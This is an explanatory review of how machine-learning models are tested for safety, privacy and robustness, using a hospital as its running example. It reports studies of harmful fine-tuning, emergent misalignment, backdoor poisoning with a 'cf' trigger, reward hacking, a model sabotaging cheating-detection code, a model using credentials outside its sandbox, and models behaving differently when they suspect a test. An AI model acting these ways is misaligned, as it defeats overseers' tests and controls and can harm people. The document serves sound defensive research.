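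Safety scores can change a lot between versions with similar names. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) describes a test in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine the model. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, released by Anthropic five months earlier. The newer version did better on this test, but further training can also make a model less safe.

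### The 2023 finding on fine-tuning

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues as evidence that fine-tuning can weaken safety training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2, and then sent them 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

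Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents, raised its harmful completion rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions with no harmful intent also raised the rate, from about 5% to roughly 30%. The second result is more worrying for a hospital, since its staff would have no reason to suspect their own data.

Both models are long out of date, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current models. A 2024 follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, offers an explanation that may still apply. Safety training mainly changed the first few tokens of an answer. A model that began with "I can't help with that" went on to refuse, while one that began with "Sure" usually complied. Fine-tuning therefore had to change only a few tokens to undo the refusal.

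The researchers tested this by penalising changes to those first tokens during fine-tuning. On Llama 2, the success rate of an attack with harmful examples fell from about 89% to about 5%. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could impose this penalty on its customers, but someone who had downloaded the weights could leave it out.

### Safeguards meant to last

Researchers have tried to build safeguards for open-weight models that survive any further training by users. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a 2025 conference paper by Qi, Wei and colleagues, re-tested two such methods, RepNoise and TAR, whose designers had reported that they withstood fine-tuning attacks. Qi, Wei and colleagues found that small changes to the attack, such as using a different random seed or shuffling the training data, could be enough to defeat the safeguards.

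A durability test is an attack on a model's safe behaviour, so if the behaviour survives one fine-tuning recipe, that proves little about whether it would survive others. A tester needs to vary the data, learning rate, number of steps and random seed, and report the worst result.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model has withstood further training better than adding safeguards after pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text that could help someone make biological weapons, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

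However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt. The method also suits only knowledge that legitimate users don't need. For example, a hospital can't remove everything about lethal doses from a model that has to warn doctors about them.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with the training examples. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) called this emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws without mentioning them. The model then gave some harmful answers to questions that weren't about code, such as recommending violence or saying that AI should enslave humans.

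Another model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Betley and colleagues discarded incoherent answers and counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment. On eight questions they had selected, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time and the original model essentially never did. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The score therefore depends strongly on the choice of prompts, although even 6% is a large change to result from training on code.

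In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, and the same code produced almost no misalignment. The model therefore seems to have learned from the apparent deception, not only from the code. In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when a trigger was present. The trained model then gave misaligned answers only with the trigger, so the misalignment acted as a backdoor. When the work appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, the researchers reported misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases for some models.

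Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. A hospital fine-tuning a medical assistant should therefore also test it on subjects other than medicine. The researchers wrote the data to be harmful, though, so the result doesn't show that a few mistakes in a hospital's records would have the same effect.

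The change may be fairly easy to reverse, at least in simple cases. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that training on a few hundred harmless examples restored a model's good behaviour. It also identified a pattern of internal activity that rose as the model became misaligned, and linked it to villainous characters in the training text. A developer could monitor that pattern as an early warning.

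*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study from Anthropic, was less reassuring. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) first taught a model about tricks for passing coding tests without solving the problem. They then trained it on real coding tasks where those tricks worked, using reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model learned to cheat, which is known as reward hacking, and also became misaligned in other ways. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for detecting such cheating 12% of the time.

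Standard safety training then made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but the misalignment persisted in tasks where it acted as an agent. A hospital that tested only the chat interface would have missed the misalignment. Telling the model during training that the tricks were acceptable in that setting prevented most of the spread, apparently because cheating then no longer implied bad intentions.

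### Testing during training

These results give developers a reason to test before training ends. If harmful behaviour first appears after a particular batch of tasks, the developer can examine those tasks and return to an earlier checkpoint. Testing only the final model can reveal the behaviour but not when it arose. Developers also use unreleased models internally, so harm can occur before any release test.

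*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's newest system card, for Mythos 5.2, covers reward hacking during training, tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, behaviour during pilot use, automated audits and outside testing by AISI. In the earlier card for Mythos 5, Anthropic tracked grader awareness, which is the model's reasoning about how a grader would score its answer. Grader awareness increased during training, differed between groups of coding tasks and was lower in deployment settings.

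OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) describes a similar mix of methods. The company runs fixed tests for known risks, monitors models during training and internal use, simulates deployment, and has auditors search for failures that the fixed tests miss. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

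In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's monitoring did not cover reinforcement learning runs when METR's review began (Constantin, 2026, *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*). OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes monitoring that now covers every such run for its most capable models. In an April 2026 risk update, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring and evaluation processes during the development of Mythos Preview, though it did not believe they posed significant safety risks.

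Most of this evidence comes from the companies that sell the models. Outside access is growing slowly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026, describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI and assess how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

If developers test a model during training and use the results to train it further, it may learn to do well on the tests without becoming safer. They therefore need some tests that never influence training, and they still have to test the final checkpoint.

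### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This awareness can make a safety test a poor predictor of behaviour in real use, where the model may not think it is being tested.

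Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.5% of cases when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, the measured rate is

0.96 × 0.5% + 0.04 × 10% ≈ 0.9%.

The tester would report a misbehaviour rate of 0.9% for a model that misbehaves ten times as often in use, when it doesn't suspect a test. More test cases would only make that misleading figure more precise.

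The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, because a model can consider that a situation might be a test without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic's own figure comes closer to measuring an effect. As cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed audit transcripts, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the awareness appeared to shape a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

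cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. That is a fair criticism. If the model behaved more cautiously in those transcripts, the audit was too optimistic, but the 43% would be the same if the model had become careless because it thought nothing was real.

Researchers can answer this more directly by changing a model's awareness of being tested. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning. Covert behaviour increased when they removed passages about being tested, and decreased when they inserted such passages into reasoning that had none. The effect was clear but partial, perhaps because the edits left some awareness in the model's internal activity.

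OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks, both in safety tests and in comparable decisions from real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was measuring changed the success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the rate in opposite directions.

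The two findings are compatible if models respond mainly to what they think a grader wants. A model that correctly guesses a test's purpose may look safer than it is. It may also ignore a warning if it mistakenly thinks the test is about finishing the task. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* supports this reading. Its model often recognised an alignment test, reasoned about it at length and still chose the misaligned action. The reasoning seemed to concern the grader or the reward more than whether the scenario was real.

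Further training can make models more aware that they are being evaluated. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Anthropic reported a steady rise in awareness during reinforcement learning for Claude Opus 4.5, and unpublished data on the open model OLMo 3.1 show a similar jump after pretraining. A test that worked on an early checkpoint may therefore be less informative about the final one. Awareness may also become harder to detect. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

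Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the incident in which Mythos 5 affected real people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they advise developers not to dismiss a bad result on the grounds that the model thought the scenario was fake. In replays of the incident, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

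A harmful action in a test is therefore stronger evidence than a harmless one, even though Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that harmful actions may be more common in tests than in real use. A hospital could check its own model by comparing test results with logs of similar decisions by staff and software on the wards. It would have to repeat the comparison after fine-tuning, which could change both how the model behaves and how readily it recognises a test.

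## How a defence against one risk changes the others

Training a model to withstand adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause errors, can make it more vulnerable to membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a particular record was in its training data. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) tested six such training methods on image classifiers. On a dataset of face photographs, all six made the attacks more successful.

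Three of the methods are forms of adversarial training. The other three are verifiable methods, which compute an upper limit on the error that any allowed alteration could cause and train the model to lower that limit. The table gives the accuracy of the best attack on each model. Half the candidates were members, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Training method | Yale Face | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 (photographs) |
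|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9% | 57.1% | 57.4% |
| Adversarial, standard | 68.8% | 64.5% | 75.7% |
| Adversarial, distributional | 64.1% | 59.5% | 67.2% |
| Adversarial, difference-based | 65.6% | 58.8% | 67.1% |
| Verifiable, duality | 64.5% | 50.6% | Not tested |
| Verifiable, abstract interpretation | 67.1% | 50.8% | Not tested |
| Verifiable, interval bounds | 76.1% | 52.7% | Not tested |

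Adversarial training teaches a model to give the same answer when someone slightly alters a training image, but this works poorly on new images. The standard adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 96% of altered training images but only 47% of altered test images. An attacker can exploit this gap by slightly altering an image and guessing that it was in the training set if the model stays confident. This attack does not work against the ordinary model, which the alterations fooled every time on both training and test images.

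More robust models leaked more. The attack was right 66.5% of the time when training used alterations of up to 2 brightness levels, 72.4% at 4 levels and 75.7% at 8. Song and colleagues also retrained models with a few images left out, and found that each missing image affected the robust model more than the ordinary one.

The verifiable methods did reduce the risk on Fashion-MNIST, but those models classified only 75 to 90% of their own training images correctly, compared with 100% for the ordinary model, and a model that hasn't learned its training data can't reveal much about it. When Song and colleagues applied the duality method to a fifth of CIFAR-10, which was small enough for the model to fit well, the attack's accuracy rose from 71.5% to as much as 78.5%.

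Most of the models fitted their training images almost perfectly, so a carefully trained robust model might leak less than the table suggests, at least on average.

### Overfitting and memorisation as common causes

When a defence against one risk raises or lowers a different risk, researchers call it an unintended interaction. In 2023 Duddu and colleagues surveyed the known cases and proposed that two things lie behind them. One is overfitting, the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. The other is memorisation, which they measure separately for each record:

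mem(*i*) = Pr[correct on *i*, trained with *i*] − Pr[correct on *i*, trained without *i*].

Here "correct" means matching the label in the dataset, even if that label is wrong. Suppose a hospital has mislabelled a scan. If models trained on the scan give the wrong label 95% of the time, and models trained without it do so 5% of the time, its memorisation score is 0.9. A routine scan might score 0.01, because models usually label it correctly whether or not they trained on it. A model can memorise a few odd records without overfitting much overall, so a small gap between training and test accuracy doesn't rule out memorisation.

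A defence that changes either quantity will probably affect every attack that depends on it. The survey includes these examples:

| Defence | Other risk | Reported effect and likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Reconstruction of training data | Easier, because the gradients look more like recognisable images |
| Removing outliers and retraining | Membership inference | Higher for some remaining records, because the model memorises the next most unusual ones |
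| Differential privacy | Unequal accuracy between groups | Worse, because clipping and noise hit small groups hardest |
| Differential privacy | Evasion | Often easier, because training records end up closer to the boundary between classes |
| Training for equal treatment of groups | Membership inference | Higher, because the model memorises some minority records |
| Publishing explanations of predictions | Membership inference and model stealing | Easier, because explanations reveal where the boundary lies |

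The second row means that if a hospital deletes the records of its most exposed patients to protect them, other patients may become the most exposed.

Duddu and colleagues also offer a rule for predicting untested interactions. They list factors that influence overfitting and memorisation, such as the size of the model or how differently it treats training records and new ones. For each factor, they note whether it rises or falls with a defence's effectiveness and with a given risk. The rule predicts that the defence will increase the risk if the two directions match and decrease it if they differ.

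The factors often conflict. Six of them are relevant to both adversarial training and membership inference, and according to the survey's entries, four point to a lower risk and two to a higher one. Song and colleagues measured a higher risk. Duddu and colleagues resolve such conflicts by using expert judgement to decide which factor dominates. Here, an expert would probably choose how differently the model treats members and non-members, because most inference attacks rely on that difference, and would correctly predict a higher risk. But that result was already known, so the predictions Duddu and colleagues made for two untested interactions are better evidence, and their experiments supported both. Because the rule depends so much on judgement, it is still more useful for choosing which interactions to test than as a substitute for testing them.

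### Differential privacy against a backdoor

The survey found mixed evidence on whether differential privacy protects against poisoning. Differential privacy limits each record's influence, which should help, but some studies traced the benefit to particular settings, such as how tightly the training program clips gradients. Another study found that private models could be more vulnerable than ordinary ones, because privacy and poisoning reduced accuracy on the same records. All of these studies used small or simple models.

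In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) present a software library for measuring interactions and use it to test a much larger model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, Meta's 3-billion-parameter language model, on 67,349 records to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. To plant a backdoor, they inserted the meaningless string "cf" at a random position in some records and gave those records the attacker's chosen label.

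They then compared ordinary training with DP-SGD, which clips each record's gradient and adds noise. In a separate experiment, they tested a defence called ONION, which deletes words that make a sentence less probable under a language model. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over five runs.

| Poisoned records | No defence | DP-SGD, *ε* = 8 | DP-SGD, *ε* = 1 | ONION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
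| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 7.9% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% | 8.1% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 8.3% |
| Accuracy on clean sentences | About 96% | About 94% | 88 to 90% | 93 to 94% |

DP-SGD almost eliminates a backdoor planted with 67 records, roughly halves the success of one planted with 673, and does practically nothing against 3,367. Waheed and colleagues explain this by group privacy, the weakening of the guarantee as an attacker adds records. Because *k* records can multiply the chance of a result by at most *e*<sup>*kε*</sup>, multiplying it by *τ* takes at least

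*k* = ln(*τ*)/*ε*

records. This accounts for the direction of the results but not for the numbers. Suppose an unpoisoned model gives the attacker's label to 2% of triggered sentences by mistake. The attacker needs to multiply that by 50 to reach 100%, and at *ε* = 1 the formula requires only ln 50, or about four records. The proof therefore offers no useful limit against 67 poisoned records, or even against 6. DP-SGD did far better than its guarantee, much as it has in tests of membership inference.

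The reason is clearer from the individual training steps. Suppose each batch holds about 1,000 records and the noise has the same scale as one clipped gradient. With 67 poisoned records in the dataset, an average batch contains one, and the noise can easily hide its effect. With 3,367, a batch contains about 50. Their gradients point in much the same direction because the records all train the model to follow the same rule. The sum of those gradients can therefore be up to 50 times as large as one gradient, while the noise stays the same size.

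The measured effect of DP-SGD depends on how many poisoned records the tester uses. With 67 records, it cut the attack's success by 97 percentage points. With 3,367, it lowered accuracy by nearly 8 points without reducing the attack's success. Testing at only one of these scales would give a misleading picture of the defence in general. Testing with 6 records would also be misleading, because the attack is unreliable at that scale even without a defence. In the undefended runs of the ONION experiment, its success ranged from 2.1% to 33.9% depending on the random seed.

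An attacker who knows that a hospital uses DP-SGD can add more poisoned records if she has access. The hospital therefore needs to estimate how many records an outsider could influence, and to look at the results for that many poisoned records.

ONION's results hardly change with the number of poisoned records. It cleans both the training data and the sentences that the finished model receives, and it removed the trigger from every triggered sentence in every run. The model still misclassifies about 8% of triggered sentences, but these are probably ordinary mistakes, since it also misclassifies about 6% of clean sentences. At these settings, ONION also reduces accuracy less than DP-SGD does at *ε* = 1.

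ONION works by spotting odd words, such as "cf" in the middle of a film review. It might miss an ordinary phrase, such as the company name in a file path that some experiments used to trigger a harmful command. DP-SGD doesn't depend on what the trigger looks like, so ONION isn't necessarily the better defence. Using both might cover more attacks than either alone, but Waheed and colleagues didn't test this, and their library can't yet combine two defences that both act during training.

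### Does adversarial training make a model easier to steal?

Waheed and colleagues copied adversarially trained models by training new models on the originals' answers. They suggest that adversarial training may make a model easier to steal, because the copies often matched the originals more closely as the originals became more robust. On a set of face photographs, agreement between copy and original rose from 88% to nearly 100%.

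The evidence for this is weak. The comparison gives no figures for stealing an undefended model, but another experiment in the same paper does. On CIFAR-10, copies of undefended models agreed with the originals 86.5% of the time, almost the same as the 86.8% for copies of the most strongly defended model. On census records, agreement was slightly higher without the defence.

The face model with nearly perfect agreement had also dropped in accuracy from 83% to 66%. It may have been giving the same answer for most people, which would make it easy to copy but not very useful to steal. Waheed and colleagues acknowledge that the effect could come from weak training.

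### Testing defences in combination

A hospital will usually want several defences at once, and these can interfere with each other as well as with other risks. The first difficulty is getting them to run. Sharma and colleagues surveyed 35 published defences for Landseer, their system for testing combinations:

- 11 had no public code.
- 4 more dropped out because they were designed for tables of data, while Landseer works with images.
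- 6 of the remaining 20 had bugs that nobody could fix.
- 14 ran and gave consistent results, some after small repairs such as updating an old software package.
- 11 of those 14 went into the system.

So only 40% of the original 35 were usable, even before considering whether they worked together. The four excluded for their data type might have been the most relevant to a hospital with tabular records.

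Sharma and colleagues ran more than 700 combinations of the 11 defences on CIFAR-10. They tested for interference by comparing each combination with the same combination minus one defence. Suppose a hospital has watermarked its model by planting a secret behaviour that would let it recognise a stolen copy. If adding adversarial training lowers watermark detection from 95% to 80%, the loss counts as severe because it exceeds the 5% threshold. A change of 2 to 5% counts as moderate, and the system ignores smaller changes.

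The same loss will often appear in larger combinations that include both defences. The software therefore attributes it to the smallest combination in which it occurs, rather than to a defence added later.

The 2% threshold seems too low. Sharma and colleagues allowed differences of up to 3% as normal variation between runs when checking whether published results could be reproduced. Some of the "moderate" interference could therefore be due to chance, especially with several measurements on each of 700 combinations.

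### Stage and order

Whether two kinds of defence conflict can depend on when each one acts. Adversarial training and removing unusual records before training, a defence against poisoning, each scored better when the two were combined. Removing backdoors from the model after training also defends against poisoning, but it conflicted with adversarial training. Watermarking was likewise compatible with removing unusual records but conflicted with removing backdoors, perhaps because many watermarks are themselves a kind of backdoor.

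The order of two defences within a stage can also matter. A hospital could filter out unusual records and then add its watermarked examples, or add the examples first and then filter. When these were the only two defences, both orders gave similar results. When the pipeline also included adversarial training or backdoor removal, filtering first preserved the watermark better. This is probably because filtering second discards some of the watermarked examples, which weakens the watermark and makes it easier for later steps to erase.

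More than 95% of the combinations that included a defence applied before or during training had some interference. Sharma and colleagues suggest that defences applied later may be easier to combine. That makes sense for a tool that only inspects a finished model, since it doesn't change the weights, but it can't replace private or adversarial training.

In a large combination, adding a fingerprinting tool or an explanation tool appeared to raise accuracy on hostile inputs by more than 5%. Fingerprinting identifies stolen copies of a model by characteristics it already has. Neither tool normally retrains the model, so it isn't clear how either could make it more robust. Variation between runs or a difference in how the pipeline measured robustness seems a more likely explanation.

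### Comparing predictions with tests

Sharma and colleagues compared their results with earlier findings for 15 pairs of defences. In their table, the results confirm earlier work on 13 pairs, of which 6 conflict and 7 do not, and contradict it on 3. Their text gives 8 and 7 instead of 6 and 7, which doesn't add up to 13. One pair, adversarial training with fingerprinting, is counted as both confirmed and contradicted because the earlier studies disagreed.

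Much of the earlier work comes from DEF\CON, a method that Duddu and two colleagues designed to predict, without running an experiment, whether two defences will conflict. In all three contradictions, DEF\CON's designers had reported no conflict, but Sharma and colleagues measured one. The pairs were adversarial training with fingerprinting, adversarial training with explanations, and differential privacy with fingerprinting. DEF\CON had also wrongly predicted that adversarial training and backdoor removal would be compatible, which its designers discovered when they tested the pair.

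These errors were all predictions that defences would work together when they didn't, so a hospital should be more cautious about a prediction of compatibility than about a prediction of conflict. But not all the disagreements are evidence against DEF\CON. For one pair, the two teams used different explanation tools, datasets and models. The Landseer test also counts a conflict if any one measure gets worse by more than 2%, which makes conflicts easy to find.

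Some earlier experiments on combining two defences measured the effect on only one of them. One study that reported no conflict between adversarial training and fingerprinting checked that the fingerprint survived, but didn't report whether the model was still robust. Any test of two defences together needs to measure how well each one works, along with the model's accuracy on ordinary data.

Landseer's results come from one dataset and one small image network. The differential privacy setting was *ε* = 50, which is too loose to give a meaningful guarantee. A hospital using *ε* = 1, which adds much more noise, can learn very little from a finding that differential privacy is compatible with another defence at *ε* = 50. Sharma and colleagues also kept each defence's original training settings, so some conflicts between defences may disappear with better tuning.

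They also assume that combining defences doesn't create new kinds of attack, but it could. For example, a thief might use the explanations that a hospital publishes with its predictions to find and remove the watermark. A system that runs only the standard attack for each defence wouldn't detect this.

### When privacy techniques are combined

Even two defences that both protect privacy may work badly together. Obiefuna, Oyeneye and colleagues (2026) tested combinations in *PRIVACYBENCH*, using brain scans of people with and without dementia and photographs of skin lesions. The table gives the brain-scan results for ResNet18, a common image network.

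| Training method | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 10 minutes |
| Federated learning | 98% | 11 minutes |
| Federated learning with secure aggregation | 98% | 17 minutes |
| Differential privacy alone | 57% | 8 minutes |
| Federated learning with differential privacy | 13% | 236 minutes |

Secure aggregation keeps its accuracy because it leaves the total of the updates almost unchanged, whereas differential privacy deliberately adds noise.

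Obiefuna and colleagues conclude that federated learning and differential privacy are fundamentally incompatible, which goes well beyond their evidence. They used only three participants, each with a very different mix of patients, and strict privacy settings of *ε* between 0.5 and 1. The number of participants matters a great deal. If each hospital adds independent noise with standard deviation *s*, the average of *N* updates has noise of

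*s*/√*N*,

which is 0.58*s* for three hospitals and 0.06*s* for 300. A federation of three is close to the worst case.

Differential privacy alone reduced accuracy from 98% to 57%, so federated learning can't have caused the whole loss. For a second type of network, the vision transformer, differential privacy alone gave 50% accuracy, and the model did no better than chance on a measure that corrects for lucky guesses. One of the federated versions had 48% accuracy but did slightly better on the corrected measure.

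The 24-fold increase in training time is also for just one of several versions. Another version took less than four minutes, though it was no more accurate. The result gives a group of three hospitals reason to run a trial before committing to this combination, especially at strict settings, but it doesn't rule out the combination for a much larger group.

### Hiding updates from the server or inspecting them

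Federated learning also has a conflict between privacy and robustness that more participants won't remove. Gradients can reveal patient records, so hospitals want to hide their updates from the server. But protecting the model requires the server to inspect each update, because a hospital may send a poisoned one. Duddu and colleagues describe robust aggregation, in which the server detects suspicious updates and leaves them out. Secure aggregation is meant to prevent the server from inspecting individual updates in this way.

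Suppose three hospitals have the updates 5, 7 and 9, but the third dishonestly sends 900 instead. A server with access to all three values could take the median, 7, and the false value would do no damage. With secure aggregation, the server receives only the total, 912. That total may look suspicious, but the server can't identify which hospital is responsible or recover the correct total. A more careful attacker might send 12, and the total of 24 wouldn't look suspicious.

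There are several ways to get some of both protections.

Each hospital can prove cryptographically that its update is within an agreed size limit, without revealing the update. If the limit is 10, the dishonest hospital can add at most 1 to the honest total of 21. The limit stops crude attacks, but a small update can still plant a backdoor in the model, particularly if the attacker repeats it over many rounds or controls several participants. As with DP-SGD, limiting each contributor's influence doesn't stop a large enough group of attackers.

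The participants can also run the inspection as a secure computation, so that the server learns only the median or the filtered average of their updates. This is the most direct way to inspect the updates while keeping them private, but finding a median or comparing distances securely takes far more computation than adding numbers, and a model may have billions of weights. A trusted execution environment could do the same inspection much faster, if the participants are willing to trust the hardware.

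A less demanding option is to divide the hospitals into groups and apply secure aggregation within each one. With 30 hospitals in six groups of five, the server can compare the six group totals and discard one that looks wrong. But each hospital's update is now hidden among five instead of 30, which makes patient data easier to expose. Smaller groups would make a poisoned update easier to locate but increase this risk. Discarding a group also loses the updates from up to four honest hospitals.

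With all of these inspections, it is also hard to distinguish a dishonest hospital from an unusual one. A children's hospital in a federation of general hospitals will send updates that look different from the rest, and a filter may reject them round after round. The finished model would then work poorly for children, even though nobody had attacked it. To detect this, the federation would have to test the model separately on each hospital's patients. A hospital whose updates the server keeps rejecting would also need a way to prove that its data is genuine.

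## Whether any single method could cover everything

A hospital would like one test that a model either passes or fails. The argument that no such test can exist has seven premises:

1. The properties concern different things: a record, an input, a dataset, a computation or a behaviour.
2. Their units do not convert into one another.
3. Attacks give lower bounds on risk, and proofs give upper bounds under assumptions.
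4. The set of possible attackers is open.
5. Results do not add up when a developer combines defences.
6. Later training can void earlier results.
7. Confidentiality can deny an evaluator the access that other tests need.

Premises 1 and 2 together imply that the evidence alone cannot determine a single number. Premises 3 and 4 apply even when only one property is evaluated, and premise 4 is one reason attacks give only lower bounds. Premises 5 and 6 count against the fallback of testing each property once and adding up the results. Premise 7 concerns who can run the tests.

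Some of these limits are permanent, while others remain only because nobody has found a method yet. The argument shows that no single measurement can cover everything, but it does not rule out a single procedure that collects and links several measurements of one model. Prototypes from 2025 and 2026 do parts of this.

### 1. The properties concern different things

A model can be perfect by one standard and terrible by another because each standard covers something different. Differential privacy compares training with and without one record. Robust accuracy concerns changes to an input, a poisoning certificate concerns changes to a dataset, and cryptographic secrecy concerns the messages that parties exchange during a computation. A safety test concerns the model's behavior. For example, a classifier that calls every scan healthy reveals nothing about its training records, and no alteration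 to a scan can change its answer, but it would miss every case of cancer.

One could reply that a shared template can describe all the attacks. Wang and Luan sort them by direction: data to data (removing a watermark from an image), data to model (poisoning), model to data (membership inference) and model to model (stealing). For the data-to-data group, they describe an attacker who looks for the method *U* that maximises

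Pr[*V*(*U*) = 1], subject to *S* ≥ *τ* and *C*(*U*) ≤ *B*.

Here *V* indicates whether the attack worked, *S* measures how much useful content survives, *τ* is the least the attacker will accept, *C* is the cost and *B* is the budget. The same form would fit many other attacks.

The template is a good way to state assumptions, but every property still needs its own *V*. Wang and Luan's taxonomy puts little emphasis on adversarial examples because other surveys cover them, and it has no category for a model that does harm when nobody attacks it. They put jailbreaks in the data-to-model category but list jailbreak success among the measures for the data-to-data category. They also report that the field has no unified benchmark for attacks that build on one another. In their own experiments, they measure watermark removal by image similarity and harmful fine-tuning by a separate harmfulness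 score.

No single method can cover safety, confidentiality and robustness, and more research won't change that, because a result about one property doesn't determine the result about another. This doesn't rule out using several methods.

### 2. The units do not convert

No exchange rate links an *ε* of 2 to a robust accuracy of 65%. But people compare unlike risks all the time, and insurers put prices on both fires and floods. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, try to do the same for attacks on machine learning, scoring each type of attack from 0 to 10. The system's owner fills in a questionnaire with a particular attacker in mind, such as a customer. The software then works through these steps for each attack:

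1. It multiplies together the owner's answers about the conditions the attack needs, such as the ability to alter training data. Each answer is a number from 0 to 1. It takes the logarithm and rescales it so that the most feasible attack on the list gets 1 and the least feasible gets 0.
2. It estimates the attack's success rate from published papers, giving more weight to systems that resemble the owner's.
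3. It multiplies feasibility by success rate to get a likelihood, separately for digital and physical versions of the attack, and combines the two as *L* = 1 − (1 − *L*<sub>digital</sub>)(1 − *L*<sub>physical</sub>).
4. It multiplies *L* by an impact score *I*, based on the owner's ratings of how bad each consequence would be.

The final score is

*S* = min(10 × *L* × *I*, 10).

The weights come from the owner's answers and from matching weights that the designers fixed in advance. There is no measurement of how many patients' data would have to be exposed to be as bad as one wrong diagnosis, so the owner decides. A hospital and its insurer could therefore reasonably give the same model different scores.

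The printed formula for *I* multiplies (1 − severity) across all consequences, so a single consequence of severity 0.8 gives an impact of 0.2, and the worst possible consequence gives zero. According to the text, impact should rise with severity, so the formula should presumably be one minus that product. The rescaling in step 1 also gives the most feasible attack a score of 1 however difficult it is, so two hospitals can't compare their scores.

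The success rates are another weak point. ChatGPT-4o extracted them from papers, and a manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy of 0.8. Even with perfect extraction, the rates would still depend on each paper's test conditions, which made a large difference in the common benchmark for poisoning.

Shapira and colleagues tried the system on six real applications, and three experts rated its overall accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average. The experts had seen the rankings before they rated them, and nobody compared the scores with actual attacks. In one demonstration, adversarial retraining cut the top evasion score from 5.984 to 1.795. The software calculated the new score by multiplying the old one by the attack's 30% success rate after retraining. The old score already included the success rate before retraining, so this calculation is correct only if the attack had always worked before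 retraining. The privacy scores stayed the same, although adversarial training can make membership inference easier.

FRAME could still help a hospital decide which tests to run first. But no single method will ever cover everything, because measurements can't determine how much one harm matters compared with another.

### 3. Attacks and proofs bound risk from opposite sides

When the auditor has enough control over training, some audits of DP-SGD give a lower bound close to the proved *ε*, so a hospital would know the worst-case leakage almost exactly. Better attacks and tighter proofs can therefore narrow the gap between the two bounds.

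Closing the gap between the lower and upper bounds still takes both an attack and a proof, so doing so wouldn't produce a single method. The problem is worse for safety, because a proof needs an exact statement of what it rules out, and nobody has a complete definition of harmful behaviour. Evaluators can show that a model misbehaves at least a certain share of the time on some set of tasks, but they have no general upper bound to compare that share with.

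### 4. The set of attackers is open

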